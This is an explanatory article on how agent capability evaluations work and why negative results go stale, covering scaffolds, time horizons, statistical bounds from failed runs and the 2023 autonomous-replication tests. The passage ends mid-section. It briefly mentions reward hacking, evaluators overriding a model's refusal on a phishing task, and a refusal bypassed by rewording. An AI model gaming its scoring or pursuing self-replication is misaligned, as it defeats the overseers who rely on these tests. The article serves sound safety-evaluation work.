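# How long negative capability evaluations of AI agents stay valid

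## What an agent evaluation measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web, and act on the results. In an agent evaluation, the agent attempts a set of tasks and evaluators record which attempts succeed. If the agent fails all or most of the tasks that would show a particular ability, the result is negative. Claims that AI cannot do something are often based on negative results. But new models appear every few months, so a claim that was accurate in spring may be wrong by autumn. How long it stays accurate depends partly on what the evaluation measured.

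### How an agent works

An agent consists of an underlying model and a scaffold. The underlying model is a trained language model that takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file by itself. The scaffold, which many recent papers call a harness, is a program that gives the model its tools, prompts and memory and runs its actions in a loop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. The request is only text, so the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model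 returns a message with no tool call.

Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text) that it can handle in one call. An agent's prompt grows with each tool call, and hundreds of calls may fill the window. Codex then replaces the history with a condensed version. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built an earlier set of agents on much the same loop for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), including a simpler scaffold that dropped the oldest actions. Either way, the model can lose a fact it needs, and the resulting failure will look as if the model caused it.

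A run is one attempt at a task, and a person or a program grades it. Kinniment and colleagues had a person grade each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. Most large test suites now grade automatically, for instance by running checks on the code the agent wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

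An agent's results on the same task vary between runs, so evaluators repeat each task and must choose how to combine the results. An agent that succeeds on 75% of runs has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three of three runs and a 98% chance of succeeding on at least one.

### Time horizon

The percentage of tasks an agent passes means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and used their working time as the measure of difficulty (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). The shortest tasks take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that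 it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

To find it, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula is easier to use when written as the odds of success, which equal $(h/t)^{\beta}$.

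OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's report as putting the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so $(137/25)^{\beta} = 4$, which gives $\beta \approx 0.815$. The curve then gives a success rate of about 66% for a one-hour task and about 26% for an eight-hour task. An evaluator who gave GPT-5 a handful of eight-hour tasks would mostly have seen failures, even though the curve predicts success in roughly one run in four.

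These averages over tasks hide a lot of variation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep working, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from contractors who are new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

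In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### What a score depends on

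An agent's score depends on the scaffold, the budget, the choice of tasks and the scoring rule as well as the underlying model, though readers tend to credit it to the model alone.

Across generations of models, the model accounts for a very large share of the difference in scores. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a late-2023 version of GPT-4 has a 50% horizon of 3.6 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes on the same suite of tasks. Models of the same period differ less, and the scaffold can affect scores more than the choice of model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, where six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. The paper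 argues that scaffolds often explain more of the variation in scores than models do, but it limits this claim to long tasks and models of comparable strength, which excludes a comparison between a 2023 model and a 2026 one.

The ranking of scaffolds can change with the model and the benchmark, so evaluators cannot assume that the best scaffold in one evaluation will be the best in another. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found such changes after crossing four scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks, in more than 52,000 runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar evidence from a smaller experiment, in which switching only the scaffold setting moved one model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed which model came last. The size of that effect is uncertain because each combination was tested on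 only 15 tasks, with a single run of each.

Budget covers everything an agent can run out of. The main item is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, but time limits, retries and computer memory count too. A run that hits a limit is usually scored as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens. Some limits are harder to notice. Engineers at Anthropic describe how a momentary spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that some companies hosting models cut responses off below the limit they advertise.

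When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimate for the late-2023 GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Neither model had changed. METR had also moved to new evaluation software, but it attributes most of the shifts to the tasks and to chance. Such estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, and the new range for GPT-5 is 117 to 480 minutes.

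The scoring rule can err in both directions. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. The opposite error is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR has people review suspicious runs for reward hacking and rescores them. Tasks can also be faulty. An audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench found instructions to write a script that didn't say where to save it, although the checks looked in one particular place. According to Anthropic, when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts, the most likely explanation is a faulty task. The statistics applied after grading also affect the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that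 correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

### Score and ceiling

A benchmark result applies to one model in one setup. A model's capability ceiling is the best it could do with any scaffold, prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and budget. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, and the elicitation gap is the difference between its measured score and its ceiling.

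A model's score can be far below its ceiling. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory gives model A 40 hacking tasks, with a plain scaffold and 200,000 tokens per attempt, and A solves 6 of them, or 15%. Another team gives the same model better tools for reading long program outputs, and it solves 11. With ten times the tokens it solves 15, and after fine-tuning on similar exercises it solves 20. The ceiling is therefore at least 50%, and the first test had an elicitation gap of at least 35 percentage points. Both figures are minimums because nobody has tried every possible scaffold. As long as the passes are genuine and not luck, a score gives a lower bound on the ceiling, but only a lower bound.

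Evaluators can narrow the gap between what an agent does in a test and what it can do. Before the full test, METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks to pick a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure what their agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do. When a model refused a task such as writing a phishing email, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence saying that the model would make a plan, and let it continue from there.

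Many published scores are not meant to show the most a model can do. Epoch AI notes that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding out what the best systems can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. A leaderboard built to compare models will therefore tend to understate what they can do.

### Two meanings of "underestimate"

Suppose the same company releases model B six months later. The laboratory gives it the original test, with the plain scaffold and 200,000 tokens, and B solves 18 of the 40 tasks, or 45%. A repeat like this, with tasks and scaffold kept as close to the original as possible, is called a rerun. Someone then says that the early evaluation underestimated AI.

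That could mean that the test understated model A's ability, as it did here, where A scored 15% but could reach at least 50%. Or it could mean that readers took the 15% as a fact about AI in general and applied it to B, which was wrong by 30 points. The two errors are independent. If A's ceiling had been 15%, the test would have measured A correctly, but a reader who applied the result to B would still have been 30 points off. B's success is therefore no evidence that the test of A was poor, though people easily treat it as such. Better elicitation on A corrects the first error but doesn't show what B can do.

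In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested their agents on 12 tasks related to self-replication, and the agents completed only the easiest. The researchers wrote that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", and separately warned that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

A forecaster can expect progress and still make the second error. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, knew that the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and guessed that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the miss is unclear. The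 forecast underestimated how far the next models would surpass Opus 4.5, and Cotra's account does not rest on any flaw in the measurement of that model.

Which of the two errors is the main concern depends on the document. A safety report usually covers one model that a company has released or is about to release. Kwa and colleagues point out that many developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide what safeguards their models need, so a model whose capabilities are underestimated could be released with too few. A reader can judge this risk by looking at how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists the minimum a report should disclose, including the model version, scaffold, allowed tools, and retry and timeout rules.

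The second error is more common with research papers, because people often read them months after the tests. The scores may be accurate for the models tested even though the abstract's claim about what language models cannot do is out of date.

Readers of news reports can easily make both errors, because the reports leave out the setup and the date. In November 2026 METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This negative result holds for the models METR tested, in the setup METR gave them, with METR's own researchers as the graders.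 Concluding that AI cannot design evaluations would require evidence about other setups and about models that did not yet exist.

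## What a failed test rules out

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether language-model agents could, on their own, acquire money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines and adapt when something went wrong. They called this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. The agents failed most of the tests. How much those failures show about the ability depends partly on statistics and partly on how the tasks relate to it.

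### The 2023 replication tests

The team built four agents on Claude and two versions of GPT-4 and gave each agent one run at each of 12 tasks, for 48 runs. Nine runs succeeded, all on four tasks: finding a password in a file system, listing the most-read BBC articles, looking up a vote count on Wikipedia, and placing a phone call through Twilio, a service that lets programs make calls. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. Some of these sound simple, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet or counting the dogs in a picture. Others required long technical work, such as setting up a language model on a rented server or writing a new language-model agent.

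The most elaborate task was a phishing attack, in which a GPT-4 agent had to obtain the university login of a real student who had volunteered to play the victim. The agent had to research the student, design and host a fake login page, write a plausible email and send it from a believable address. The researchers oversaw every step and let nothing be sent outside the organization. The agent drafted an email and built part of a login page, but it made several serious mistakes and never obtained the password.

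Nobody corrected the agents' mistakes during a run. In earlier rounds, the team had fixed errors that looked minor. Without that help, an agent could nearly finish and then fail over something very small.

An outside programmer repeated the exercise with a home-made GPT-4 agent and described the results in *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*. The agent completed every task that the ARC Evals agents had completed and also created the Bitcoin wallet. On the dog picture, it sometimes wrote a script that called Amazon's image-recognition service, then misread the reply and reported one dog instead of three. The comparison isn't exact, because the programmer approved each command and could edit it, and had to reword the password task to get past a refusal. Still, the same model did more in a different scaffold. The ARC Evals team had also seen other agents count the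 dogs or come close, and did not claim that GPT-4 couldn't count them.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded only that casual users of Claude or GPT-4 were unlikely to be able to create dangerous autonomous agents. They declined to put an upper bound on the risk from either model. One reason for caution was that the later of two GPT-4 versions completed three more tasks than the earlier one, though OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be more helpful and less harmful, not to make it better at replication. They thought the tests gave little assurance about a successor with, say, 100 times the effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods), unless evaluators also tested it partway through training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no capability evaluation can set an upper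 bound with current methods.

### How tightly failures bound a success rate

Statistics does provide one kind of upper bound, on the success rate of a particular agent at a particular task. Suppose the agent has the same chance $p$ of success on every run, and that the runs are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were high, a long row of failures would be a surprising coincidence. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the coincidence would happen only 5% of the time:

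$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

In the 2023 tests, four agents each attempted 12 tasks once, so a task that no agent completed produced four failures. An agent that failed every task would have produced 12, and all four agents failing every task would have produced 48. The 6% bound requires all 48 failures, so it does not apply, because at least one agent succeeded on four of the tasks. Counting only the 32 failures on the other eight tasks does not justify a 9% bound, because it selects the tasks by their results, and anyone who runs enough tasks will find some that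 no agent completed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of all-failure records, attaches a similar condition to its own bounds, which no longer apply as they stand if the evaluator decides what to count after seeing the responses.

The formula behind the 53% figure assumes one agent with one success rate, but the four failures on the Bitcoin task came from four different agents, so 53% is a bound on their average success rate. If one agent would have succeeded 95% of the time and the other three never, all four would still fail in one test out of 20. The bound for the best agent is therefore 95%, the same as after a single run. This is the relevant bound for misuse, because a criminal would have reason to choose the best agent.

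Kinniment and colleagues also ran their agents at temperature 0. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature controls how much randomness the software uses when choosing among them. At 0 it always picks the most likely token. If nothing else changes, repeated runs are identical, so a hundred failures give no more information than one. They show that the model's most likely course of action fails, but the agent might have succeeded with a slightly less likely one.

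In practice, small numerical differences in how computers run large models make their output somewhat random even at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this by running three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at a higher temperature. Even at temperature 0, an agent's total score varied by several percentage points between runs. Temperature also affected the average score of DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for coding, which solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in one scaffold, and 34.4% and 19.2% in the other. It made no significant difference for Devstral-2. An agent that fails at temperature 0 may therefore do much better at another temperature or no better, and an evaluator can find out only by running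 it at other temperatures.

If an agent fails every attempt at a task, its estimated success rate is 0% whether it made four attempts or 400. The upper bound on its true success rate, however, is 53% after four failures and 0.7% after 400. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats a task's estimated success rate and the uncertainty of that estimate as separate quantities.

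### Repeated attempts

A success rate too low for a small test to detect can still be high enough to matter. An agent that completes a task 1% of the time will almost always fail a single run, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 300. In general, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the success rate per attempt.

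After $n$ failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on an agent's success rate is the rate at which $n$ further attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. An evaluator who has seen 48 failures in 48 attempts cannot rule out a 95% chance that the agent will succeed at least once in the next 48. That is a worst case, and the likely figure is lower. Someone who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after those failures, put the chance of a success in the next 48 attempts at about one half. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success over $k$ attempts is below 10%, an evaluator needs roughly $28k$ runs that all fail, or about 2,800 runs for 100 attempts.

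Retries raise an agent's benchmark score by less than its average single-attempt success rate suggests. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems in one attempt and 52.9% within five, in the better of the two scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues tested it with. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, five attempts would have solved 88%. But problems differ in difficulty, and retries add nothing on those the agent always solves and little on those it almost never solves. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) notes more generally that averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty overstates the gain from repetition.

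On any single task, the chance that every independent attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average of this chance over many tasks can shrink much more slowly, following a power law, when enough of the tasks have very small success rates. An earlier study, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), found that models from the same family have similar curves of success against number of attempts, shifted horizontally. A weaker model can therefore match a stronger one from the same family if it gets many more attempts. If a model completes a task once in several hundred attempts, its successor may complete it routinely.

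*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that the success rate on some tasks may be zero, in which case no number of attempts will help. But sampling cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one. An agent with a 1% success rate will fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time. Attempts can also fail for the same reason. If a model misreads the instructions in the same way every time, an evaluator learns little more from 100 attempts than from one, and a user is little more likely to get a success.

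Retries help most when the person using the agent can recognize a success and loses nothing by failing. Someone looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can leave an agent running all night, but a phisher whose first email alarms the victim may not get a second chance.

### Milestones and partial credit

When the success rate is very low, running the whole task over and over is an expensive way to learn anything. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get more out of failed tests in their evaluations of the Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities. They divided each task into milestones that the agent had to pass in order. They then started the agent at each milestone in turn, from a state in which a person had already done the earlier work, and ran it several times from there. If $M_i$ stands for passing milestone $i$, the chance of completing a task with $k$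 milestones is

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2 \mid M_1)\times\cdots\times P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$$

In "Implement paper", one of DeepMind's self-proliferation tests, two Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. From those 40 failures per model, the researchers calculated, at 97.5% probability, that the chance of success in one complete attempt was below 1 in 2,700. The bound is this low because the chances of passing each milestone are multiplied together. For example, a 14% chance at each of four milestones gives about a 1 in 2,600 chance of completing the whole task. Getting the same bound from complete attempts would take about 10,000 failures and no successes.

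That saving depends on the assumption that an agent must pass every milestone in order. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten multi-step tasks that agents could sometimes complete, using 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs from each milestone, to compare its estimates with real success rates. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent had passed every milestone in order, only one of the ten real rates fell outside the estimated range. When any run with the right final answer counted, seven fell outside it, and the method underestimated success because agents reached the answer by routes that the milestones did not cover. The researchers had picked highly sequential tasks, which should favor the method, and they expected the bias to be worse in real work such as debugging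 a large program.

Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks the agents failed even with milestones. The agent proposes several next actions, ordered from most to least probable, and a human expert takes the first one that looks like progress. Each time the expert takes proposal number $i$, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by $1/(i(i+1))$. Even taking the first proposal halves the estimate, so an agent that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimated success rate of about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on every task they tried, and that its estimates had little relation to the real rates. Underestimates are the dangerous errors in a safety test, because they make an agent look less capable than it is.

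A bound on the chance of success in one complete attempt also doesn't determine the chance over many attempts, which depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a 1% chance of success per try, and the agent can make 100 tries in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is 1.8%. An agent that saves its files as it goes is closer to the second case.

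Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to a record like DeepMind's, with ten failures at each of four milestones. They calculated how many tries at single milestones an agent could make while the record still supported, with 97.5% confidence, a chance of completion below 1%. The limit is at least 169 tries if each failure wipes out all progress, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation, and 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

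Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing each milestone never rises above the rate in the test, whatever has happened before. This assumption can fail if a hidden cause affects success at more than one milestone. Suppose an agent reads the instructions correctly in 5% of attempts at a two-milestone task and then passes both milestones. In all other attempts, it fails both. Tests of each milestone would find a 5% success rate, and multiplying the two rates would give 1 in 400, although the real rate for the whole task is 1 in 20.

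Partial credit requires less statistics, because an evaluator only has to record how far each run got, as Kinniment and colleagues did with their grade of "partially complete". This distinguishes between agents that all score zero, since one that cannot log in to the server is further from success than one that fails at the last configuration file. *DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial data analysis, uses a language model as a judge to find the earliest milestone that a failed run missed, and accepts intermediate results regardless of the method the agent used.

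Knowing where runs fail is useful because a small gain in per-step reliability can turn near-certain failure on a long task into frequent success. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right completes a 50-step task 0.5% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the task 22% of the time, and at 99%, it does so 61% of the time.

However, good intermediate work does not always lead to a good result. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on biological image analysis, a human expert scored the process in 20 runs. These scores had essentially no correlation with the outcomes ($r=-0.03$). Five runs that failed almost completely received process scores between 0.74 and 0.82. Partial credit is more useful for identifying which obstacle remains than for estimating how soon an agent will get past it.

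### The argument from easier tasks

Kinniment and colleagues considered their tasks easier than autonomous replication. By this reasoning, an agent that cannot set up a server cannot run copies of itself around the world. The UK's AI Security Institute later built a test suite, RepliBench, from components of this kind. Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks some ability often have the same form. For example, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use failure on a set of test problems as a proxy for inability to find security flaws, assuming that the problems and test conditions represent the real world.

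Failure on a smaller task can be strong evidence that an agent cannot do a larger one, provided the larger task requires the smaller one. An agent that replicates itself must get a copy running somewhere, so its chance of replicating cannot be higher than its chance of getting a copy running. Its chance of replicating will usually be much lower, because every other step has to work too. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of twelve independent steps has only a 7% chance of completing them all, so success on individual steps is weak evidence that it can do the whole task.

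Some easier tasks are not components of the harder one, though. Replicating does not require counting dogs, so an agent's failure to count them is evidence about replication only because it is a rough sign of general competence. An agent may also find a way around a component that looks essential. ARC Evals expected that an agent might pass the dog task by finding image-recognition software or by getting a person to look at the picture. Similarly, an agent that can't configure a server might pay someone who can, or a criminal using the agent could configure it for the agent.

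The comparison also has to allow the same number of tries, because an agent's success rate in a single run at one step doesn't limit its success rate on a whole task that allows retries. In the 2023 tests, an agent had one run at setting up a language model on a server. An agent loose on the internet might have weeks to keep trying. If its success rate per try is 1%, it will almost certainly fail a single test, but 100 tries would give it a 63% chance of getting past that step.

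A model may also fail an easy task but succeed at a harder one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, using pairs of questions in which the easier one required only some of the steps of the harder one. For example, one easy question gives the number of houses and the number of bedrooms in each, and asks for the total number of bedrooms. The harder version adds the number of windows in each bedroom and asks for the total number of windows. When GPT-4 Turbo answered the harder question correctly, it also answered the easier one correctly 92.2% of the time, averaged over coding, mathematics and instruction-following. Most weaker models were less consistent, and the lowest figure was 51%.

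The argument from easier tasks infers failure on a harder question from failure on an easier one, and we can use the published rates to calculate how well that inference holds. On the coding pairs, GPT-4 Turbo got 85.5% of the easier questions and 80.8% of the harder ones right. Its consistency, the share of correctly answered harder questions for which it also got the easier one right, was 88.1%. It therefore got the harder question right and the easier one wrong in 80.8% × 11.9%, or 9.6%, of pairs. Since it missed the easier question in 14.5% of pairs, it still solved the harder one about two times in three after missing the easier one. For Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, the same calculation gives about 4%.

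These were short questions rather than agent tasks, and the models are old, but the contrast between the models has a general explanation. A strong model gets most easy questions right, so its few failures are often slips it wouldn't repeat, while a weak model's failures more often reflect something it cannot do. Failing one component is therefore weaker evidence of inability in a strong model than in a weak one, unless the failure persists over many runs. *Safety Cases* (2024) is stricter, requiring that the system still fail after its developers have fine-tuned it on the components.

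The 2023 tests met neither standard because they used one run per agent and no fine-tuning on the tasks. Their better evidence is that all four agents failed the same eight tasks, and that the phishing run went wrong at several points. Slips alone are unlikely to explain so many failures on tasks easier than replication. That pattern supports the conclusion about casual users of GPT-4 and Claude better than any bound calculated from the number of runs.

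## How much better tools and budgets raise the same model's score

In 2023 a programmer with a home-made scaffold got GPT-4 to create a Bitcoin wallet, a task that ARC Evals' agents had failed. Researchers have since measured such gains by starting from the same model and changing its prompts and tools, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts or training. Each gain is a lower bound on the elicitation gap, the amount by which the first test understated the model's ability. Measured gains range from zero to more than 50 percentage points, and most of the largest come from replacing a setup that suited the model poorly.

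### Repairing prompts and tools

An agent can fail for reasons largely unrelated to the task's difficulty. The model may write a tool call in the wrong format, or a tool may cut off output the model needs. METR (2024) calls such a bottleneck "spurious" if it is easy to fix and "real" if there is no obvious fix. Evaluators have to read transcripts to tell the two apart. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own tests and found refusals and tool-use faults. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail result alone can misrepresent what an agent can do.

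METR's test of o1-preview shows how much a better scaffold can raise a model's score. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, after training it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that, in a simple scaffold, the model did worse on METR's tasks than existing public models. It wrote sensible plans and gave good advice, but struggled to use tools and respond to what they returned. METR spent a few days adapting the scaffold, which now chose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview did as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

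In the adapted scaffold, the o1 models advised other models, so the comparison does not hold the model strictly fixed. METR had the final version for only six days. It declined to put an upper bound on the model's abilities because a little work had already raised the score so much and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A report written after the first round of tests would have ranked o1-preview below models it could match.

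A single fault in the software around a model can lower its score by many points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in three scaffolds on 445 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and it scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. The lower score coincided with responses that hit the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. They also cite an experiment in which the same model and scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects the scaffold to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one.

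### Changing the scaffold

Scaffolds differ in how they organize the model's work. ReAct, one of the simplest, is little more than the basic agent loop. In METR's Triframe, the model suggests a strategy in one call, proposes actions in several more, and rates the proposals in others. The scaffold then runs the highest-rated action. Anthropic's Claude Code is a simple loop that can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Subagents are separate calls to the model with their own instructions. A more elaborate scaffold gives the model more chances to catch a mistake, but also more instructions to follow.

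The largest well-documented gain comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% in the benchmark's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the benchmark's team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team confirmed this, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports a score of 78%.

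In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found a similar effect when it compared Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line, with OpenAI's Codex. The table shows both comparisons.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard scaffold | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| CORE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
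| CORE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| CORE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

GPT-5.4 leads its smallest version, nano, by 13 points in the Terminus-2 scaffold but by less than 3 in Codex. Someone who saw only the Terminus-2 scores would conclude that the small models were much weaker at this work. But Terminus-2 is not a poor scaffold in general, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in it, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported.

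METR found no such advantage for the developers' products. In February 2026, it compared the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. To judge whether a difference could be chance, it recalculated the horizons many times on random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Time horizon estimates are imprecise, so the test could have missed a moderate difference, but it probably would have detected a doubling like the one on CORE-Bench.

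One likely reason is that both products are designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help to a nonexistent user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its plan after getting poor results. METR's own scaffolds also worked well already, which left less to gain. By contrast, CORE-Agent was apparently a bad fit for Opus 4.5, as was Terminus-2 for the GPT models.

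Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same scaffold, a check that most earlier comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of problems, and so did repeating the run with the same scaffold. On the larger set, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were demonstrably under 5 points. There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode, which had lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score, beat a minimal scaffold by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest problems.

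Many published scaffold gains of a few points may therefore be noise. GPT-5.4 mini's 12-point gain in Codex is too large to be noise, since SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks and Liu and Han could usually detect a difference of about 5 points with 445 tasks.

Averaged over many models and benchmarks, the choice of scaffold affects scores much less than the choice of model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates one effect for each model and one for each scaffold, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model effects span a range of 0.451, and the scaffold effects span 0.087. This method assigns each scaffold the same effect on every model, so it hides cases where a scaffold suits one model better than another. On the multilingual office tasks of *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% in Claude Code and 70% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78% and 79% in all four scaffolds tested.

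### Stronger models and scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) preregistered the prediction that scaffolds matter less as models improve. If this is right, the elicitation gap will shrink without any effort from evaluators. The study tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, another had the model plan, act and rate its progress in separate roles, and the third had it write a complete plan before acting.

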